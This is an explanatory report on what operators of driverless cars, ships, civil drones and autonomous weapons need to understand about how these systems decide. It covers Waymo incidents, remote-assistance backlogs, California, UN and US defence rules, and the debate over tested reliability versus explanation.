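The drone now leaves the ridge at about 6.7 percent risk instead of 9. The manufacturer may reasonably call the update a safety improvement, but an operator who relies on the old figure will post the recovery crew on the wrong route.

The manufacturer can publish the planner's new weight as a number. When engineers retrain a learned policy, however, many or all of the network's weights may change at once, and the engineers may not be able to list every effect on the policy's behaviour. Retraining may even alter choices that they did not intend to change.

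A change in settings that sounds like an improvement can also make a system worse. Israelsen and colleagues simulated the delivery truck on a large road network and varied how many steps ahead its planner looked. Looking 25 steps ahead worked well and looking one step ahead came fairly close, but looking 4 to 19 steps ahead worked badly, possibly because the truck could foresee enough danger to hesitate. Increasing the look-ahead from one step to ten would therefore have made deliveries worse. On a smaller network, looking six to ten steps ahead had worked well, so what operators learn in one area can also be wrong in another, even when the software has not changed.

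The operator should therefore record the software version with every finding, and keep a set of simulated missions to rerun after each update. Four flights with the ridge's risk set at 3, 7.5, 9.75 and 12 percent would be enough to reveal the new weight. The drone takes the ridge on the first two before the update, but only on the first afterwards. Summaries that contrast the old and new versions could help the operator find changes that these missions miss.

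Self-assessment doesn't remove the need for these tests. If the simulator still contains the old decision model, its forecasts will describe the drone's old behaviour. Even if engineers update the simulator, a good record of forecasts for the old version is little evidence that forecasts for the new one will be accurate.

Updates can also make a constraint unnecessary. After the Watchkeeper drone WK006 crashed, the inquiry panel recommended both a software fix and advice on planning landing routes. Once the fix works, the advice is much less necessary. If nobody has recorded why a constraint exists, later operators may keep it for years because they are afraid to remove it.

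Operators shouldn't lift a constraint just because a software update was supposed to fix the problem behind it, as the Army's 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software showed. It is safer to recreate the original failure in simulation with the new software, and to lift the constraint only if the failure no longer occurs.

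## What must those who run driverless cars, ships and civil drones know?

The operator of the supply drone sets its route and limits, sends it out and reviews the log afterwards. Civil transport companies divide this work among several people, some of whom never see the vehicle.

### Who does the tasking

Passengers in a robotaxi, a driverless taxi that people hail by app, do very little of it. Under California's testing rules, which appear in the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a passenger may summon a vehicle or enter a destination but has no role in operating it. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

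A fleet manager makes the larger decisions, such as which streets the cars may serve, in what weather, and when to call them back. In California, the DMV approves the area where the cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews the company's plan for passenger safety. When Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, asked the commission to approve its plan for a larger area in 2026, the commission's staff requested more detail on how it would protect riders during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

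A remote assistant sits at a screen, sometimes in another country, and helps cars when their software can't determine with confidence how to proceed. A single answer from the assistant can decide whether a car goes or waits, although the assistant doesn't choose the trip.

The master of an autonomous ship may work ashore. For drones, European rules distinguish the drone operator, often a company, from the remote pilot. On an autonomous flight, in which no pilot can intervene, the drone operator must make sure someone is responsible for each task in every phase. Such a flight is the closest civil equivalent to sending the supply drone beyond radio range.

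### What an operational design domain leaves out

Operators of driverless cars, ships and civil drones all need to know where and under what conditions the vehicle is allowed to operate. For cars, the operational design domain usually summarises these limits. California's definition includes the geographic area, type of road, speed range, weather, time of day, and whether certain traffic or road features are present. The DMV enlarged Waymo's domain in Northern California in November 2025, and Waymo publishes a map of it.

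A fleet manager can first use the domain to rule out streets and weather that the designers did not plan for, but it contains very little about what the car will do within those limits. The supply drone's domain might be "daylight, moderate wind, loads up to five kilograms". An operator could memorise that and still not know that the drone leaves the ridge at 9 percent risk.

A Waymo recall over freeway driving shows how much it can matter that operators understand how their cars make decisions. According to the company's account, published by the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026), its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones in six events in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo gave two possible reasons: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly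 prioritised avoiding other hazards.

The second reason concerns how the system weighs one danger against another, much as the supply drone trades off minutes against risk. An operating domain that lists "freeways" can't show this. A fleet manager could learn it only from the engineers, from tests with road closures, or from incidents.

Without better knowledge, a manager or regulator has to set broad limits on the vehicles' operating domain. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that in November the DMV ordered Waymo's cars off all California freeways after more encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The ban includes freeways without roadworks. A narrower limit would require up-to-date information about closures and an accurate account of when the fault occurs.

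People outside the company know even less. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Waymo declined to disclose "specific system boundaries" and other details of its system's capabilities and limitations, because competitors could use them. That concern is reasonable, but city officials have to plan for these cars in an emergency, and they can't tell from the map what a car will do when the traffic lights fail.

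### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and by its own count they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go. The car then waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

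Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC a more detailed account in January, and the city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo's cars meet dark traffic lights, at first without notable problems by the company's account |
| 2:20 pm | The first firefighters at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
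| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
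| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The city calculated that staff may have had to retrieve cars after as many as 64 of the remaining stops.

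Neither Waymo's figures nor the city's measure the effect of the confirmation requests exactly. Waymo's total overstates it because it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. The city identified 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but its staff were too busy to record everything. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and one lasted 53 minutes.

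A backlog like this can build even if requests exceed capacity only slightly. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of remote assistants on duty at about 70 worldwide, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The company has not disclosed how many requests the assistants receive, so the following rates are invented. If each assistant needs 30 seconds per request, the 70 can together answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 160 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 14 minutes, 280 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait two minutes for an answer. After 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend its service after the surge began, the wait is nearly eight minutes.

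Waiting cars can also make the backlog worse by blocking the cars behind them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent. Smith also considered whether the jams occurred because the wireless network failed or the cars rejected the assistants' advice, but Waymo's account points to the backlog.

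A manager who knew exactly what one car does at a dark traffic light could still have failed to predict what hundreds would do at once. Requesting confirmation is a cautious rule for a single car. Waymo had adopted it early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. But those outages, like the supply drone's fifty windy flights, were a poor guide to different conditions, here a much larger fleet and blackout.

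The fleet manager needed to know how often the cars ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights and how many requests the assistants can answer. With these numbers, the manager could have set a limit in advance, such as recalling the cars once requests reached 80 percent of capacity. At 5:55 pm, suspending the service could no longer prevent the jams, because cars already on the street still had to park or return to a depot, and some had to cross dark intersections on the way.

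Waymo made two changes to address the problem. An alert now warns staff when requests about failed traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. The second change should shorten the queue by shifting some decisions from the assistants to the cars, but it also means that people check fewer of the cars' judgements about intersections. Waymo has not published a comparison of the cars' judgement with and without confirmation.

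Beyond a software fix, the city wanted the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises in which the company and city agencies test them. To prepare these exercises, it also wanted to know when and where each stop happened. Waymo had at first treated even the number of stops as confidential but later chose to disclose it.

The next disruptions had different causes. KQED reports that the mayor asked the state for new standards after robotaxis stalled on 4 July 2026. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An alert that counts requests about dark traffic lights won't detect a flood, but one triggered whenever many cars stop or request help in one area could catch problems that nobody had listed beforehand.

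### Answering a car's question

A remote assistant can answer quickly and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent an assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

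A month earlier, Waymo had notified the regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after incidents with school buses. This time, the car stopped correctly but then drove on because of a human's answer.

The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the answers of seven driverless-vehicle companies, all of which said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The report points out that the Austin case casts doubt on this. It also raises the possibility that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame, but neither seems the most likely cause, because the assistant was in Michigan and the typical one-way delay to Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds.

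The type of question a car asks may matter more. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was approaching. But when a car asks whether a bus's signals are active, it has less to check the answer against, because it asks when its own reading is uncertain.

An assistant needs to know what the car will do with each answer. If "No" means the car will drive on, an assistant with a poor view should have another option that keeps the car stopped. The assistant should also know which answers the car can check and which it will accept without checking.

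Waymo trains its assistants with lectures on what the driving system can do and with simulations based on real events. They must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. The company assesses their work for correctness and speed, which doesn't directly measure whether they can predict the car's next action.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that its assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see what the car plans to do. Seeing the plan is especially useful with a question like the one in Austin, because an assistant who sees that the car plans to pass the bus has a reason to look again.

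None of the seven companies disclosed how often their cars receive remote help. That figure would help a city judge how badly a surge of requests might affect the streets. It would be a less useful measure of the cars' autonomy, because Waymo's cars also send requests when they could proceed without help, and the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. After the power cut, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

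### What the rules require

California regulates remote assistance more closely than the other authorities considered here. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The January version, the last the DMV published for comment, requires companies to train remote assistants and test their knowledge of the driving system, their tools, and when to pass a problem on. Companies must certify assistants separately for each type of request. They must also explain to the DMV how they assign requests and decide how many assistants to have available.

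The last requirement is the most relevant to the San Francisco backlog. Seventy perfectly trained assistants would still have fallen behind if the cars had sent more requests than they could answer. The rules don't set a minimum number of assistants per car. A minimum would be hard to choose because the number of requests depends on the software and the conditions.

California also requires driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. Officials can order the cars out of an emergency area, and companies must pass the order to their fleets within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California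 Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*.

The first UN regulation on fully automated driving systems is not yet in force, although several news reports called it adopted. A UN forum on vehicle standards approved it on 24 June 2026. The UN notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July, and they have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The draft will fail only if more than a fifth object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. It won't apply directly in the United States, which is not a party to the underlying agreement.

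Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show under the regulation that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk. They do this mainly through a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The safety case is mainly for the authority that approves the vehicle, but a fleet manager could also learn a great deal from it, particularly from its assumptions about when remote help will be available.

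Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is law, but most of its scheme depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have it fully working in the second half of 2027. The Act requires safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, it gives the fleet manager's job a legal form by providing for licensed operators, who have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act largely leaves the question of how well these operators must understand the vehicle's decisions to the regulations.

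The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in January 2032. The drafters agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. A master ashore would depend even more on displays than the officers of the Royal Majesty did. The drafters also use an "operational envelope", which resembles a car's operational design domain and leaves out much the same things.

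European aviation guidance comes closest to requiring explanations. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The paper separates what engineers and investigators need from what pilots and controllers need during operations. An explanation that is adequate for an accident inquiry may therefore be useless to a pilot with ten seconds to act.

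This 2024 paper is non-binding guidance. The agency published a first proposal for formal specifications in November 2025. The paper concentrates on systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more fully autonomous systems for later. It is therefore least useful to operators who must get an explanation before take-off because their drone will make its own decisions while out of contact.

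### Passengers and fleet staff

Researchers who study explanations in driving have focused much more on passengers than on fleet staff. In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues sort the people who need explanations into three broad groups: end users such as passengers and pedestrians; developers and technicians; and regulators, insurers and accident investigators. Fleet managers and remote assistants don't fit neatly into any of these groups, because they use the system every day like end users but need some of the technical knowledge of developers and technicians.

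Studies of passengers are a poor guide to what operators need to know, because passengers need different information. During the power cut, the message "The traffic light is out, and this car is waiting for confirmation" would have been accurate and probably reassuring for a passenger. A remote assistant would also have needed to see the intersection and know what the car would do after a "yes". The fleet manager would have needed to know how many other cars were sending the same request.

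## What do military rules require operators to understand?

The law of armed conflict requires a commander to judge an attack before launching it. A weapon that searches for its own targets may be out of contact when it finds one, so the commander may not be able to guide it at that point. A robotaxi, by contrast, can wait for a remote assistant's answer when it can't determine whether to cross a dark junction.

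### Judging an attack in advance

Two rules of the law of war depend on prediction. The rule of distinction allows armed forces to attack only fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places these duties on the people who plan an attack or decide on it. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian, which is hard to do once a weapon is out of contact. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts both rules.

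A commander who aims a missile at one building has to predict the effects of hitting it. With a weapon that chooses its own target, the commander also has to predict the choice. Take an invented munition that circles over a road and attacks trucks carrying radars. In tests it recognised 90 percent of radar trucks and mistook 1 percent of ordinary lorries for them. Its results would differ greatly between two roads:

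| | Quiet road | Busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Radar trucks present | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian lorries present | 100 | 900 |
| Radar trucks it recognises | 9 | 9 |
| Lorries it mistakes for radar trucks | 1 | 9 |
| Civilian share of its apparent targets | 10% | 50% |

The law sets no percentage at which an attack becomes disproportionate, because that also depends on how important it is to destroy the radar. But a commander who knows the test results and doesn't know what traffic uses the road can't judge whether the attack is proportionate. The test results also may not hold if the tests took place in a desert and the road runs through a wet forest. So the commander needs to know the weapon's strengths and weaknesses and how it will behave in new conditions, which are also the two things that matter most for tasking the supply drone. An explanation of why the munition struck a particular lorry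 comes too late, because the commander has to make this judgement before the attack.

Commanders can also reduce how much they have to predict. If reconnaissance shows that one stretch of the road will be free of civilians for the next ten minutes, they can confine the munition to that stretch and that time.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks of operators

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012. It covers only weapons, so it wouldn't apply to the supply drone unless someone armed it. It classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means an operator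 can step in and stop them.

The directive doesn't ban any of these. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. Those are largely decisions about tasking. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a stricter account from a Pentagon official, who said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which sets out how officials may approve weapons that select targets without further human intervention.

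"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. The US government has said that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example of how this can cause difficulty. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if it attacked unlawfully. The commander would at least need to know, before launch, whether the swarm will keep searching or stop.

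The directive's demands on understanding fall under training, interfaces and testing.

Training must teach operators and commanders how a weapon's autonomy works, what it can do and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The 2012 version of the directive already listed decoys, spoofing and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported. A crew using the radar munition would therefore need to learn how it responds when the enemy fits a fake radar to a civilian lorry. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must also verify that the training and interfaces have demonstrably enabled people to exercise appropriate judgement. The directive does not specify what evidence would show this. One good test would be to have crews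 predict what the weapon will do in situations they have not seen.

The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform by itself. It must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A Patriot display that met this standard would have warned the director whose order to ready the launchers led to the loss of the F/A-18. The standard does not require the display to show how the software will classify an ambiguous track.

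Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. The radar munition would therefore enforce the ten-minute limit itself, which is otherwise only an assumption in the plan.

After a weapon enters service, the directive requires further changes to be tested for new operating states and for damage to critical safety features. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions or surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval. The directive also requires weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. After each correction, some of what operators have learned may no longer be true. The directive calls for periodic reviews of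 training but doesn't require a briefing for operators after each software change, which would be a useful addition.

Senior review applies to fewer weapons than the rest of the policy does. Three high officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to fit the second exemption, although the rules on training, interfaces and testing would still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials can waive the review for urgent military need. It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Congress has since required the department to notify lawmakers of any waiver and to report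 every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Knowing a weapon and explaining its decision

The training and interface rules all require people to understand a weapon in general, but none requires anyone to explain to an operator why the weapon selected one target over another.

The directive comes nearest to this in a clause on design, which calls for the technology and data behind a weapon to be open to inspection and "explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the harm an unintended engagement could do. The people able to explain the technology could be engineers, so a service could arguably comply with a few specialists who can explain the radar munition's classifier and a crew who have learned only where it tends to fail. That may be a sensible division of labour for tasking, but only if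 what the specialists know about its failures reaches the crew, and the reports from Patriot's operational tests never reached its crews.

A bill in the US Senate goes further towards addressing individual decisions. The draft annual defence policy bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June 2026, would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). For the radar munition, such a record might contain the sensor image, the classifier's score of 0.83 and the threshold of 0.80 it exceeded. An investigator would learn that the munition narrowly classed the lorry as a radar truck. If a neural network produced the score, the record would not show what about the lorry misled it, and someone would have to find that out by experiment.

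Such records would help operators mainly if someone turned them into findings about the weapon. The same draft would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could serve that purpose if operators can search it. Near misses are especially valuable because they are more common than accidents and kill no one.

The draft also requires that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control through a fail-safe. A munition out of radio contact probably could not fully meet those conditions. The draft assigns much of the weapons checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed cutting by two thirds. NOTUS notes that the draft also does not define appropriate human judgement.

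### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, but it may have issued one without a public announcement. By law it must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so some lawmakers could know before the public does. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to what US operators have to understand.

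The memorandum suggests what a new version might stress. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. The memorandum doesn't mention explainability or transparency. The clause on explainable technology may well stay in the new version, but nothing in the memorandum requires that. Controllability also can't substitute for prediction once a weapon is out of contact, because the operator can no longer take corrective action.

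Two other provisions of the memorandum could help operators directly. The first requires the government to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system its forces depend on without official knowledge and approval, which would at least prevent an unannounced update from changing a weapon's behaviour. The second requires a training curriculum, due within 120 days, on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. This general knowledge is useful but cannot replace training on a particular weapon. For example, an operator who knows that neural networks do badly on unfamiliar inputs may not know that a particular munition confuses cement mixers with radar trucks.

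Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within a week. In his letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, particularly if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, so that the host country would restrict US bases or overflights. Operators who had trained only with a weapon's ordinary errors would be poorly prepared for errors that an enemy had deliberately caused. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS.

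Former officials who know the policy well were calmer. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the policy's 2023 version, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul. He favoured moving quickly, but called doing so without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

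The case for moving faster rests largely on what opponents are doing. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be out of date within six months, and that the US military has to be able to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that Russia is already learning from every engagement in which it uses its V2U drone, which can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator, and that a military that waits for certainty doesn't get this experience. CSIS wants US forces to experiment with autonomy in their exercises now, train with it from the first day, and analyse every mission afterwards to learn how a system behaves and where it fails.

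Gallego and CSIS disagree less than their tone suggests. An exercise on a US range provides experience without putting a host country's civilians at risk, and post-mission analysis would produce the knowledge that the directive expects operators to have. Gallego and CSIS differ over weapons that are used in war before that analysis is complete. The later Patriot tests showed that speed alone doesn't ensure that operators learn anything, so the exercises would have to include confusing cases.

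CSIS also wants the directive to cover the software that selects targets and assigns drones to them, as well as the drones. This would matter to operators because a crew may understand the radar munition thoroughly and know nothing about the program that chose the road. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Knowing how the weapon would fly to the school could not have prevented the mistake, whether or not software proposed the target.

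### Allies, the Red Cross and the UN talks

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the policies of Australia's coalition partners and finds that their formulas differ but rest on the same body of law. The differences matter to operators who serve together.

Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, implements ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in ways of achieving it. Because a single recommended target is an output, the British principle comes somewhat closer to covering individual decisions than the American training rules do. NATO's 2021 principles include "explainability and traceability", which calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable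 and transparent, with the help of review methods and procedures. The NATO principles don't specify whether the person who must understand is an operator, an engineer or an auditor.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The radar munition example shows what this ban would add to existing law. On the busy road, the commander knows that about half the apparent targets will be lorries. Existing law may already rule out that attack, because its effects are predictable and probably unacceptable. On the forest road, nobody knows the error rate, so the ban would forbid using the munition there even if it might have performed perfectly. "Sufficiently" is nearly as vague as "appropriate", but the ICRC's position makes a lack of knowledge itself a reason not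 to attack.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its 2023 report, their expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets, area and duration of use, and give operators appropriate training and instructions. It didn't specify what the training should cover.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and that the United States, Russia and other states blocked a treaty mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. As a compromise,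 the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding until the draft is finished. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules.

For operators, a rule's wording may matter as much as whether it is legally binding. A binding duty to provide "appropriate training" would add little to what the US directive already requires. A voluntary standard could change more if armed forces adopted it and it included a concrete test, such as having crews predict how a weapon will behave in unfamiliar conditions before they may use it.

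### Who will do the training

The United States is also reorganising the people who use these systems. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Each service will set up its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. An internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes, set these dates:

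| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate its first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operating capability |

A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

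The career fields may do the most for operators' understanding. Someone who works with autonomous systems for ten years, unlike someone on a short posting, can see several versions of a planner, learn which lessons still apply after an update and pass them on. The command could also collect flight logs from all the services, so that an Army crew can learn from a Navy failure. It is uncertain whether the command will do this, because its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, stresses building cheap unmanned systems quickly and at scale, and doesn't mention training or what operators should know.

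The US Air Force faces the same question with uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside fighters. In 2025 it assigned an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how crews should use them. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a questionable goal for that training, because the best group in the US Army's convoy experiment trusted the software least. Instructors could instead give crews a set of missions, including some the aircraft is known to handle badly, and count how often they send it on the right ones.

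## Is tested reliability enough without an explanation?

If instructors can judge a crew by how often it sends an aircraft on the right missions, commanders could judge the aircraft by how often it succeeds, without asking how it decides. Several philosophers defend roughly this position. Their opponents reply that tests show reliability only under the conditions tested. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid choosing between reliability and explanation by building models that people can understand from the start.

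### The case for judging by results

Soldiers already work with partners whose reasoning they can't inspect. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) compares an opaque AI system to a combat assault dog. After long training, the dog's handler can predict what it will do in most situations and recognise those in which it may misbehave. An animal psychologist might be better than the handler at explaining the dog's behaviour but worse at predicting it. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, and each calls for a different response. Wood could tell a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows food is nearby, but the stranger wouldn't know Buddy's usual speed.

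Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes. A report by FOI, Sweden's defence research agency, quoted by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, took a similar view of current techniques. According to Wood, the people who send a system out mostly need to know when it will work and when it won't. Nobody can read an explanation during an unsupervised mission. An explanation given before departure would have to cover every temperature, light level and angle of approach that might matter, so it would either be too long to use or leave out too much to be trusted.

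Wood's objection is too pessimistic for some systems. The sentence "The drone leaves the ridge at 9 percent risk" describes a great many of the supply drone's flights, but only because its planner has a short formula. The objection fits COGLE's drones much better, because so many factors interacted there.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs also has limits. The most important one for operators is how long their familiarity with the system lasts. A handler may work with one dog for years, but a software update can change every drone in a fleet overnight. The handler can also watch the dog at work, whereas the operator of a drone beyond radio range has only the log.

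People's decision-making is opaque too. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify things, yet others can have good grounds for trusting those scientists. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, accepts that people explain their decisions imperfectly, but replies that others can still judge the reasons they give. For example, if a pilot says she chose the valley because of ice on the ridge, someone can check the weather report, even if ice wasn't her only reason.

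The case for relying on tested reliability alone is easiest to accept when operators have no time to read an explanation. At a conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, said that trust is crucial when a crew has only seconds to respond to a mass of drones (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). In his account, that trust comes from knowing that the weapon works. Hiatt has a commercial interest in this view, but an explanation would be of little use to that crew.

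Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that some decisions need explanations and others don't, whoever makes them. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins would judge it on accuracy alone, because if it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than without it. That is true only if operators keep listening as carefully as before. An operator who is reassured when the software raises no alert might miss a case they would otherwise have caught.

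Robbins also sees a problem with demanding explanations, because people can judge one only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and in that case they could write ordinary software instead of using machine learning. But people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to write the full rule. An operator who couldn't write down exactly how to recognise dangerous wind in a camera image would still see that "the ridge is white" is a bad reason to avoid the ridge.

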